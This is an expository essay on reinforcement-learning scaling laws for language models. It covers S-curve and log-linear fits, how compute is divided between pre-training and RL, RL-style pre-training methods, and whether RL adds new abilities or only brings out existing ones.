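Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's pre-training loss follows a power law in compute over several orders of magnitude (recounted in Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*). Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion, so the loss keeps falling, but by smaller amounts. If the cut is 11%, a loss of 3.00 falls to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.11.

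RL researchers usually measure the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct, which can't rise above 100%. Khatri and colleagues therefore fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute used so far, R(C) is the pass rate at that point and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. The other three numbers describe the run:

- **A, the ceiling:** the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
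- **C_mid, the midpoint:** the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- **B, the steepness:** how quickly the model goes from little of the gain to most of it.

Rearranging the formula shows that the gain so far divided by the gain still to come equals (C / C_mid)^B. At the midpoint, the two gains are equal. Doubling the compute doubles this ratio if B is 1 and quadruples it if B is 2.

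Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 61%, a steepness of 1 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.4% | – |
| 1,000 | 23.7% | 3.3 points |
| 10,000 | 40.5% | 16.8 points |
| 100,000 | 57.3% | 16.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 60.6% | 3.3 points |

A developer who looked only at the results from 1,000 to 100,000 hours would see a straight line and expect about 74% at a million hours, but would get 60.6%.

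The two laws are more similar than their shapes suggest, because well past the midpoint of the S-curve, the distance to the ceiling also shrinks as a power law, from 3.7 points to 0.4 in the last row of this example. S-curves also appear outside RL. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses them to describe the benchmark scores that developers can reach, after post-training, from a given amount of pre-training compute. Part of the contrast between pre-training and RL therefore comes from measuring a loss in one case and a percentage in the other. But the limits of a percentage scale can't fully explain why a curve flattens at 61%, far below 100%.

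### The 100,000-hour run

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test whether such curves can predict real training. They mainly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 math problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and had the model attempt each one 16 times every 100 updates. Their recipe, ScaleRL, combines methods that other researchers had already proposed.

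The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, as many as R1-Zero's RL training, but on newer chips. The researchers fitted an S-curve to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because the pass rate rises quickly then and doesn't follow the curve. The fit put the ceiling at a pass rate of 64.5%, and the second half of the run stayed close to the predicted path. A power law fitted to the same data did much worse, giving an implausible ceiling of 100%. When the researchers left out the first 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%.

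This forecast succeeded, but the test was easier than it sounds. By the fitted curve, the model had made about 93% of its total gain after 50,000 hours and about 98% after 100,000, so doubling the compute raised its score by three percentage points at most. The other forecasts also began late, when the fitted curves put the models at about 90% of their total gain. The researchers predicted shorter runs of 16,000 hours from the first 8,000, and a 45,000-hour run of a larger model from the first 16,000. These results show that researchers can predict how a run will level off once it has begun to do so, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can predict the ceiling from the steep part of the curve, where a forecast would save the most money.

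Other researchers who use the same formula are cautious about fitted ceilings. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that the ceiling can't be identified reliably unless runs are long enough for performance to level off. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which fits S-curves to a system that trains on theorems, found that its estimated ceilings moved by only 1.1% when up to 30% of the final data was removed. It still treats a fitted ceiling as a supplement to a long run, not a substitute for one.

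The 1,000 held-out test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues found that scores on the AIME rose too, so the improvement wasn't confined to that collection. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising, so that pass rate alone can't show whether gains carry over to other problems.

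### What raises the ceiling

When the researchers changed the settings or the model, the fitted ceiling moved:

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Same model, larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Same model, longer attempts | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

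Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within about 1.5 points of each other, and the researchers allow a margin of two points, so differences between settings that exceed this margin are probably real. Larger batches and longer attempts made the 8-billion-parameter model take more than four times as long to reach its midpoint, but they let it finish higher. Somebody who compared the settings after 3,000 hours would have chosen one that finished lower. The larger model did better than the smaller one while using a sixth as much RL compute, an early sign that these curves depend heavily on the pre-trained model.

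Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO appeared to raise the ceiling even more, as did using more precise arithmetic in the last layer (from 52% to 61%). Other choices, such as how to average the loss over tokens, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. In slides for a 2026 conference, Khatri and colleagues conclude that training for longer cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

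The distinction between settings that affect the ceiling and those that affect speed is less clear than the slides suggest. After assembling the full recipe, the researchers restored the original settings one at a time and trained each version for 16,000 hours. Even restoring DAPO's loss or the less precise arithmetic left the ceiling within the two-point margin. Restoring DAPO's loss lowered the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77, so the model learned more slowly but approached about the same ceiling.

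Instability probably explains the difference. The researchers' original set-up broke down after about 3,500 hours, when more than a tenth of the attempts were reaching the length limit. A fix that prevents such a breakdown can appear to raise the performance ceiling, but it adds little if other fixes have already made training stable. Khatri and colleagues still keep all the fixes, and the more precise arithmetic did help the larger model. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) classes loss design and precision as affecting efficiency, and lists training data, checker quality and context length among the factors that can change the ceiling. It uses the formula as "a reading device rather than a universal law", which seems about right because the results changed with the rest of the recipe.

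### The straight stretch in the middle

Many RL runs end before the curve visibly bends. Researchers often describe these with a simpler, log-linear law:

R(C) = R_ref + b · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R_ref is the pass rate at a chosen amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. This straight line approximates the middle of the S-curve. It can't hold indefinitely, because the line would eventually pass 100%.

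Over a short range, the two laws are nearly impossible to tell apart. In the invented example, a line that touches the S-curve at the midpoint gives a pass rate of 47.6% after compute doubles, and the S-curve gives 47.3%. But after a hundredfold increase, the line gives 88% and the S-curve gives 60.6%.

In simple RL, the average push at a success rate of p is p × (1 − p). This is largest when p is one half and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, which suggests why progress might be slow, then fast, then slow. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified version of training in which the model first picks a strategy and then an answer, and prove that both laws approximate the resulting curve well over a limited range. This is a modest result, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range.

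Their experiment is more informative. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, for 200 updates and fitted both laws to its scores. They then continued training to 350 updates, nearly doubling the compute used. They also tested the model on benchmarks from outside its training data, which Khatri and colleagues had not used for their fits.

The predictions were highly reliable for mathematics and for the average over all the benchmarks. They were much less reliable for coding and planning, because those scores fluctuated more during training. Which law worked better depended on the training problems. When a model was trained only on mathematics, its scores stayed closer to the straight line. When the researchers added about 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 in mathematics, progress levelled off, and the straight line overestimated scores by a growing margin. Both laws had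 fitted the first 200 updates almost perfectly, so the quality of the fit did not show that the straight line would later be wrong.

Meta claims a similar pattern for a commercial model. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), it says its new RL system "delivers smooth, predictable gains". Meta reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both grew log-linearly with the number of updates, and that accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks the model had not seen in training. If these results are accurate, Muse Spark was still on the straight part of its curve. But Meta is describing its own product, and it measures compute in updates, which outsiders can't convert into GPU-hours. It also describes no forecast that it made in advance and then tested, so the smooth growth doesn't show that Meta predicted the gains.

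Even if performance keeps rising in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, each gain costs more than the last. Every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, but that increase costs another $900,000 for a developer whose RL runs cost $100,000, and another $900 million for one already spending $100 million.

The yearly gain from extra RL compute also depends on how fast that compute grows. Tenfold growth every four months gives three tenfold increases a year, while the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI expected to follow is only 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. If performance follows a log-linear curve, that slowdown would cut the yearly gain by four fifths, unless developers also found ways to make the curve steeper.

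### How to spend a budget of attempts

One way to do better is to spend the same compute differently. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, count compute in attempts, which gives a developer three numbers to choose:

total attempts = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

A developer who can run about a million attempts in total, with 32 problems per update, could make 4,096 updates with 8 attempts at each problem, or 64 updates with 512 attempts at each problem. More attempts per problem make each update more accurate but leave fewer updates.

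In experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours and used three models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then stopped rising. With more attempts per problem, the model improved more slowly at first but kept improving for longer. On fairly easy problems, which the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number rose to 512, and even 2,048 attempts brought no further improvement.

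On hard problems, which the model initially solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number of attempts per problem stopped rising earlier than on easier problems. Many of the hard problems gave the model no successes at all, so extra attempts at them were largely wasted. Making more updates on the problems where the model had begun to succeed worked better.

Making more attempts in training also helped in different ways on easy and hard problems. On easy problems, it mainly made the model more dependable, raising the share of problems it solved on all four attempts when evaluated. On hard problems, it mainly raised pass@4, the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts.

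The number of problems per update mattered less than the number of attempts per problem. On the easy set, changing the number of problems moved the result by 1.9%, while changing the number of attempts moved it by 9.2%. This is compatible with Khatri and colleagues' earlier finding that attempts per problem hardly mattered, because they tried only 8 to 32 attempts with a fixed total batch and expected clearer differences with much larger batches.

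Cheng, Xie and colleagues think many attempts at each problem help because problems interfere with each other. An update that makes the model better at one problem can make it worse at another. Even on the easy set, some problems ended training with a pass rate near zero. With more attempts at each problem, the model progressed more evenly across problems.

No way of dividing the compute budget made up for having too few training problems. With 6,000 problems, results kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem. With only 500 problems, results were best at 256 attempts, and at 512 the model began to overfit, getting worse on new problems as it trained on the old ones.

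### Learning games from scratch

All these language models began RL with abilities from pre-training. Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, instead used RL to train small networks from random weights to play two computer games: Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, in which the player fights, gathers resources and explores dungeons.

The researchers first needed a predictable measure of performance. Average game score was a poor choice because an agent may improve for a long time without scoring more, then learn to open one door and collect many points at once. They instead gave each agent an Elo rating. They ran all the agents on the same 1,024 versions of a game, counted the higher scorer in each as the winner, and calculated ratings from the wins with the Bradley-Terry formula.

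These Elo ratings rose along a nearly straight line as compute grew. A tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so the agent with more compute should win about four times in five. Elo ratings have no maximum, so the scale itself does not force the line to flatten.

The researchers fitted the line to runs of between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP, then tested it with ten and a hundred times as much compute:

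| Game | Compute beyond the fitted range | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10 times | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot | 100 times | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,267 | 2,186 |

This forecast reaches much further than the twofold forecasts for language models, and errors of about 80 points are small compared with the total gains. But the Craftax results hint at a slowdown, since the last tenfold increase added only about 100 points instead of 224. The settings may explain part of the shortfall, because the researchers didn't search for the best ones at the largest scale.

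The largest Craftax run scored 54.0% on the game's benchmark, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published result. Compute, well-chosen settings and more practice all contributed to this improvement. The new agent trained on 135 billion frames of the game, while the earlier one trained on 4 billion.

In Craftax, a larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at three times that compute, and won again at ten times, which no smooth law would predict. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the order in which agents learn. Agents first learn to fight enemies, which is fairly easy. Later they discover that entering the dungeon earns more reward, and they stop fighting on the way. The network can then reuse the capacity it had devoted to fighting, so a larger one has no advantage at that stage, while a smaller one gets through more of the game for the same compute.

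One source of reward suppressed learning from another, a problem called ray interference. This interference depends on the rules of the particular game and perhaps on the algorithm, so the researchers argue against expecting a scaling law in every RL environment. Training on a mixture of coding, web browsing and office work could plausibly have the same problem, since some of those tasks will yield reward sooner than others.

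### What a ceiling applies to

Khatri and colleagues' curve applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, so using more compute in their experiments meant repeating the same problems. After 16,000 hours with the standard settings, the fitted curve is less than two points below its limit, so a developer in that position would gain almost nothing from more compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues argue that we should expect such a limit whenever the model and the problems stay the same, much as a larger network stops helping in ordinary training when there is no new data.

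That ceiling doesn't apply to RL in general, or even to the same model trained on other problems. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained the same model to operate a computer using 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, with the same settings each time. More tasks led to a higher ceiling, and with 12,000 the score showed no sign of levelling off.

Large developers keep adding tasks and replacing their base models, so they may never reach the end of any one curve. But their gains then come from the new tasks and better base models as well as the extra RL compute, so a tenfold increase in compute alone may bring much less. Khatri and colleagues leave finding a single law that covers all three factors to future work.

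## How should compute be divided between pre-training and reinforcement learning?

A scaling law for chess now covers two of these factors, the base model and the RL compute. Finding the best division of a budget requires pre-training many models and running RL from each, which is far too expensive with large language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, published in July 2026, describes doing this with chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters.

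### A small copy of the training pipeline

The chess models are language models with a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. A move takes four of them: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special cases such as check. Training had the usual three stages:

1. **Pre-training.** The models learned to predict the next token in games between people on the website Lichess, from a collection of 54 billion tokens.
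2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The models learned to write a chain of thought made entirely of chess moves. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a pre-trained model suggested several ways the game might continue. The researchers wrote these out one after another and put the best one at the end as the answer.
3. **RL.** The models tried to solve puzzles, with GRPO and eight attempts at each. The reward was 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

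The researchers counted 10 FLOP per parameter for each token in RL, compared with 6 in pre-training. Two of the 10 are for running a frozen copy of the model, which scores the token for the drift penalty.

The researchers tried 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. For each model size and total compute budget, they looked for the highest-scoring mix. With the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of the best mix rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. A poorly pre-trained model gained little from RL, so a small budget was better used mostly for pre-training. Once the model was reasonably well pre-trained, further pre-training helped less, so it was better to give RL a larger share.

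These shares are for pass@1. RL hardly changed pass@16 in the larger models, and sometimes lowered it slightly, while more pre-training often raised it. The best division therefore depends on whether a developer needs the model's first attempt to be right or at least one of 16.

### One law for both stages

The researchers fitted this formula to their runs:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

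Here L is the model's loss on human games at the end of pre-training, N is its number of parameters, T is the number of tokens it was pre-trained on, and C_RL is the RL compute. C_ref is fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP. This is the log-linear law for RL again, except that pre-training now determines both constants.

The term f(L) is the score a model reaches with 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. The fitted version is 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L), which gives these pass@1 scores on fairly hard puzzles:

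| Pre-training loss | Score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 14% |
| 0.50 | 24% |
| 0.45 | 43% |

Small differences in loss therefore become large differences in score. The models' ranking by pre-training loss predicted their ranking after RL almost perfectly, and the prediction became more accurate as RL compute grew.

The term g(N, T) is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It depends mostly on how much text the model was pre-trained on. The researchers refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time, and found that ten times as many pre-training tokens raised this gain by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, while ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

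Pre-training appears both to raise the score at a given amount of RL and to make further RL more productive. The evidence for the second effect is weaker, because progress in RL is fastest in the middle of the S-curve, and a better-trained model may be nearer the middle. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models were already close to their limit and gained little from more RL.

The typical error was about 2 percentage points when the researchers predicted each run from the other 35, but nearly 5 when they predicted all the largest model's runs from those of the smaller models. A developer would want to use the law for the second kind of prediction, to plan a large run from smaller ones.

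### The best share for RL

The researchers used the law to predict scores for combinations they had never trained, searching budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOP and models of up to 2 billion parameters. The best share for RL was about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model did. Many splits near the best one gave almost the same score, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

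RL's share of compute should rise as the pre-training loss approaches its floor, because extra pre-training then helps less. Suppose that doubling RL compute adds 2 points to the score and doubling pre-training compute adds 8. At the best split, moving a little compute from one stage to the other doesn't change the score. This happens when each stage's share is proportional to its gain from doubling, so RL should get 2 / (2 + 8), or 20%. If doubling pre-training compute adds only 5 points near the floor, RL should get 2 / (2 + 5), or 29%.

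Developers pay for GPU-hours, so they would apply this reasoning to hours rather than FLOP. If the gains from doubling stay the same, RL should still get about 28% of the hours. If RL runs at 5% of a GPU's peak speed and pre-training at 25%, those hours would provide only 7% of the FLOP. Developers have disclosed RL shares both above and below 28%, whichever unit they use.

The researchers also tested the law in mathematics. They pre-trained a language model with about a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and saved 14 versions during pre-training. They then trained each version on the same problems with supervised fine-tuning and RL. As in chess, a lower pre-training loss predicted a higher score after RL, and versions pre-trained on more text gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. But the researchers didn't calculate the best split of compute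 for this model, so the percentages come only from chess.

There are good reasons not to apply those percentages to a large language model. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 3,000 times the largest budget in the chess search. Chess also has no equivalent of the factual knowledge a language model learns from text. In chess, the loss approached its floor much faster with extra data than it does in language, which affects how soon pre-training stops being the better use of compute.

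The law also has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail. Only the 20-million-parameter runs went on long enough for the researchers to estimate ceilings, which ranged from 12% to 47%. Models with a lower pre-training loss had higher ceilings. If this is true of larger models, a developer whose gains from RL are levelling off could get more from better pre-training than from more RL on the same tasks, and the best share of compute to spend on RL would stop rising.

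### Does RL favour smaller models?

Developers must also decide how to divide compute within pre-training, since they can use the same amount to train a large model on less text or a small one on more. The usual guide is the Chinchilla rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022. It recommends about 20 tokens per parameter if the only aim is the lowest loss for a given amount of pre-training compute.

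The rule ignores the compute used for RL. Every token of every rollout passes through the model, so doubling the number of parameters doubles the compute each rollout takes. Suppose a developer plans to train on 10 trillion tokens of rollouts, at 8 FLOP per parameter for each token. This takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a 100-billion-parameter model and half as much with a 50-billion-parameter one. The compute saved would be enough to pre-train the smaller model on another 13 trillion tokens, and the smaller model would also take less compute to run for users.

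Reiner Pope heads the chip start-up MatX and used to design AI chips at Google. In an April 2026 lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has invested in MatX, he estimated how a developer would divide compute among pre-training, RL and inference for users. He started from the rule of thumb that when one cost falls as another rises, their total is often lowest where the two are equal. Applying this to the three uses of compute, he assumed that a developer spends about the same on each.

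All three costs are proportional to the number of parameters, so the model's size cancels out. What remains is a comparison of token counts, and after rough allowances for the inefficiency of RL and inference, Pope concluded that the three counts should be similar. He then guessed at the number of tokens that users receive:

- A model writes 50 million tokens a second for two months before its successor replaces it, or roughly 200 trillion tokens in all.
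- It should therefore read roughly 200 trillion tokens in pre-training.
- If it uses 100 billion parameters for each token, the Chinchilla rule recommends only 2 trillion.

Pope estimates, from inputs he called rough, that leading models are trained on about 100 times as much text as the rule recommends. DeepSeek's published figures suggest a smaller excess. V3 was trained on 400 tokens for each parameter it uses, 20 times the recommended number, and V4-Pro on about 670, or 34 times.

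The podcast's chapter title attributes the factor of 100 to RL, but in the calculation it comes from the number of tokens that users receive. If we remove RL and keep pre-training equal to inference, the factor is still 100. The rule of thumb also fits the choice of model size much better than the split between pre-training and RL. A smaller model needs more training to reach the same quality but costs less to run, so training costs rise as inference costs fall. No similar tradeoff shows that pre-training and RL should cost the same, and Pope said that developers know more than he does about which is more productive.

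The chess law gives a more direct answer, at least at small scale. With RL included, the best amount of pre-training text did not differ systematically from the amount predicted by the researchers' own Chinchilla-style law. They didn't count inference for users, and RL used less than a third of their compute budgets. At that share, the compute needed for rollouts doesn't seem to be a strong reason on its own to choose a smaller model. It would matter more to a developer that uses several times as much compute for RL as for pre-training.

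### Starting RL before pre-training ends

Both estimates assume that a developer starts RL only after finishing pre-training. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how early RL can start. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematical, and saved copies along the way. They tried RL alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, and fine-tuning followed by RL on each copy.

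After a model had been pre-trained on 4 billion tokens, a fifth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends for its size, RL raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did better at pass@1 than fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem, and about as well as fine-tuning followed by RL. RL alone trained the model on its own attempts at the problems, without using the dataset's worked solutions.

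The result for 4 billion tokens is less reliable than it sounds. In a blog post on an earlier version of the study, Bansal (2026) explains that the researchers ran RL four times from each very early copy, with different random seeds, and reported the best run. Some of the others didn't improve at all. A good run and a bad one could have nearly identical rewards during training but very different scores on new problems, so the model may sometimes have learned a superficial pattern. This stopped happening after about 10 billion tokens.

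On the harder problems in MATH, RL from the early copies was less effective than fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies:

| Change to pre-training | Effect on MATH |
|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters instead of 1 billion | Higher scores before and after RL, but no larger gain from RL |
| Another 10 billion tokens, rich in mathematics | Much larger gain from RL, which now matched fine-tuning |

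This result agrees with the chess law, in which how productive RL was depended more on the amount of text than on the size of the model. The result also suggests that the kind of text matters. A developer who plans to use a lot of compute for RL in some subject may benefit from first pre-training on more text about that subject.

The study shows that RL can work early, but not that it should start early. Bansal and colleagues ran each method until it stopped improving, so they weren't comparing ways to use a fixed compute budget. When other researchers made that comparison in chess, starting RL from a weakly pre-trained model was a poor use of a small budget. Bansal and colleagues also didn't return to pre-training after RL to see whether the model kept its gains.

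One experiment used both kinds of training at once, applying the average of an RL update and a fine-tuning update at every step. The resulting model had the highest pass@32 of any trained with one worked solution per problem, but its pass@1 was lower than that of models trained with RL or fine-tuning alone. It also kept its scores on general tests outside mathematics, while every method with a separate fine-tuning stage lowered them by several points.

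### Rewards for predicting ordinary text

A more radical idea is to make pre-training itself a form of RL. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities, treats each next token as a problem with a known answer. Given "Electric force grows with charge", the model writes a chain of thought about what might come next and then makes a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the text, which continues with "size", and 0 otherwise. Any text can supply such problems, so nobody has to write questions or tests.

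Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 1,000 updates, with eight attempts at each token. They skipped tokens that a small model found easy to predict. On the remaining tokens in new text, accuracy rose by three to four percentage points over ordinary prediction:

| Difficulty of the token | Ordinary prediction | After RL, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41.6% | 45.1% |
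| Medium | 29.5% | 33.6% |
| Hard | 20.4% | 23.8% |

The model was about as accurate as one with 32 billion parameters. Its scores on two broad tests of academic knowledge also rose by two to three points when it reasoned before answering.

The experiment started with a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and trained it on the text of 4,428 competition problems with their solutions. Despite the name, this wasn't pre-training in the usual sense, so it gives little evidence about whether a base model could learn this way from the web.

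The larger obstacle is the amount of compute required. If each of the eight attempts takes 500 tokens, and each of those tokens takes 8 FLOP per parameter, then learning from one token of text takes 32,000 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 in ordinary pre-training. A developer could do this for a small selection of tokens but not for trillions of them.

NVIDIA's method gets more information from each attempt. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, also have the model write a thought before the next token, but they reward the thought for making the true token more likely:

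reward = log p(next token, with the thought) − log p(next token, without it)

If a thought raises the probability of "size" from 0.05 to 0.20, the reward is log 4, or 1.39. If the thought lowers it to 0.025, the reward is −0.69. Under Microsoft's scheme, both thoughts would usually get a reward of 0, because the model would probably predict some other word. The probability without the thought is computed using a slowly updated average of the model's earlier weights. If the current model were used to compute both probabilities, it could raise its reward by getting worse at predicting without a thought.

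Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a billion tokens of ordinary pre-training text, rewarding only one token in each document. They compared it with further ordinary pre-training on the same text, then gave all the models the same fine-tuning and RL. These are average scores on tests of mathematics and science:

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
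| Original base model | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| With more ordinary pre-training | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| With RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

About half of the 5.7-point lead over the original model remained after post-training. The researchers also report that RLP stayed ahead when they equalised compute by giving ordinary pre-training 35 times as much text, which is the most important comparison for dividing a budget. RLP used about 35 times as much compute per token as ordinary pre-training, even though most tokens earned no reward.

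With RLP, a 12-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 42.8 to 61.3, but this overstates the lasting benefit. Nearly all of the increase came from science, where the average rose by 23 points. After post-training, the lead in science was under 6 points, so ordinary post-training would evidently have brought much of the improvement anyway. The model's score on one set of competition problems also fell from 70.6% to 57.2% right after RLP, although the model was well ahead of the comparison model after post-training.

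Hatamizadeh and colleagues criticise the Microsoft experiment for starting from a model that could already reason. Their own models were true base models, but had been through nearly all of their ordinary pre-training, and the paper proposes RLP only for the last phase. Bansal and colleagues mention two other methods from late 2025. Li and colleagues reward a model's reasoning about the next sentence by comparing it with the text, and *PretrainZero*, by Xing and colleagues, also has a model reason before it predicts. None of this work shows that RL can replace most of pre-training. If developers adopt these methods, RL is more likely to take over a small final part of that stage.

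### Rollouts as pre-training text

RL can also supply text for pre-training. An RL run produces a huge number of scored attempts. A developer can keep the ones that passed, remove any that are unreadable or repetitive, and add the rest to the next model's pre-training data. The new model then learns to predict these attempts like any other text.

Pre-training the next model on solutions found by RL works well when successes are rare. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, RL needs about a thousand rollouts to find one worth rewarding, but the next model can train on the saved solution straight away. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* cites work by Akter and colleagues (2025) on moving reasoning data into pre-training, although such data need not come from RL.

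Some of this happens even if a developer doesn't plan it. For example, the OpenAI answers in R1-Zero's pre-training data came from models trained partly by RL.

Reinforcement learning generates little text compared with the amount used in pre-training. R1-Zero's rollouts came to perhaps 53 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of V3's pre-training text. Xiaomi's larger agent generates about 3 billion tokens for each update, so 100 updates would produce 300 billion, or 1% of V4-Pro's pre-training text. A small share can still matter if it consists of worked solutions in a subject where the web has few. But the extra mathematics that helped Bansal and colleagues' model made up a sixth of its training text, a much larger share.

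Rollouts from one model's RL can be reused to pre-train the next, which makes any division of compute harder to interpret. The compute used to generate the rollouts counts as RL for the old model, while the compute used to train on them counts as pre-training for the new one. If the new model then needs less RL, RL's share of its compute will fall even though the model depends on reward as much as before.

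The chess law measures the value of RL only by the score of the model that receives it. If the successful rollouts also improve the next model, RL is worth more than the law suggests, and a developer should give it a larger share of compute. This benefit is limited because the next model will start out solving many of the old problems every time, so the developer has to find harder ones to keep RL productive.

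## Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities or bring out existing ones?

In chess, RL made the larger models better at solving a puzzle on the first attempt but hardly changed the share of puzzles they could solve within 16 attempts. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether the same is true of language models. For example, RL raised R1-Zero's single-attempt score on the AIME about fivefold. RL may have taught the model mathematics it couldn't do before, or the base model may have already been able to solve most of those problems occasionally, and RL made it do so reliably.

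The answer affects how far RL can go. If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, it can at most train the model to solve in one attempt every problem the base model can solve given many. After that, only a better base model would help, and developers should put more compute into pre-training. AlphaZero learned chess starting from random moves, so RL can create abilities in principle. But that doesn't show whether RL does so in a language model, which has already learned a great deal from text.

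### Better at once, worse in the long run

Suppose a test has ten problems. The base model solves five of them half the time and the other five 2% of the time. RL raises its success rate on the first five to 90% and on two of the hard ones to 10%. The last three need an unusual method, which training has made less likely, and their success rate falls to zero. The share of problems solved at least once is then:

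| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 47% |
| 16 | 64% | 66% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 70% |

The base model starts to solve more problems than the trained model at 23 attempts per problem. The trained model is much the better choice for someone who asks each question once, but the base model is better for someone who can make 256 attempts and use a program to find an answer that passes. Researchers call the share of problems a model solves within a large number of attempts its coverage.

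### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern on every benchmark they tried. They compared RL-trained models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly released by other groups, with the models those had been trained from, using problems in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

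Yue and colleagues also trained models themselves. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

A base model might get its extra correct answers by luck, despite bad reasoning. To check, the researchers looked at the school mathematics problems that each model solved in less than 5% of its attempts, and read the reasoning behind the correct answers. The base model solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one valid chain of thought. The RL-trained model also solved 25, and 23 of them had at least one. Programming gave the same result as mathematics, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

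The evidence is weaker for their claim that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability, and found that the trained model's answers were among those the base model was most likely to write. But they tested only two problems, and perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer. In an answer of 2,000 tokens, one decisive step with a probability of one in a million would raise the perplexity by only about 0.7%.

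Distillation did widen coverage. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed well above its base model as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can add new ways of reasoning, while current RL can't. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been through a lot of RL, and the experiment doesn't show how much of what the smaller model gained was due to that RL.

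The main objection is that these training runs were modest. For the controlled comparisons, the researchers used 2,000 training problems and eight attempts at each. Increasing the attempts to 32 improved coverage slightly, but the base model's coverage was still higher. The researchers leave open whether much more RL would change the result.

Even if RL can only bring out abilities the base model already has, it was still far from that limit in tests by Yue and colleagues. With each of the six RL algorithms they compared, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A developer could therefore get large gains from RL for some time without teaching the model anything new.

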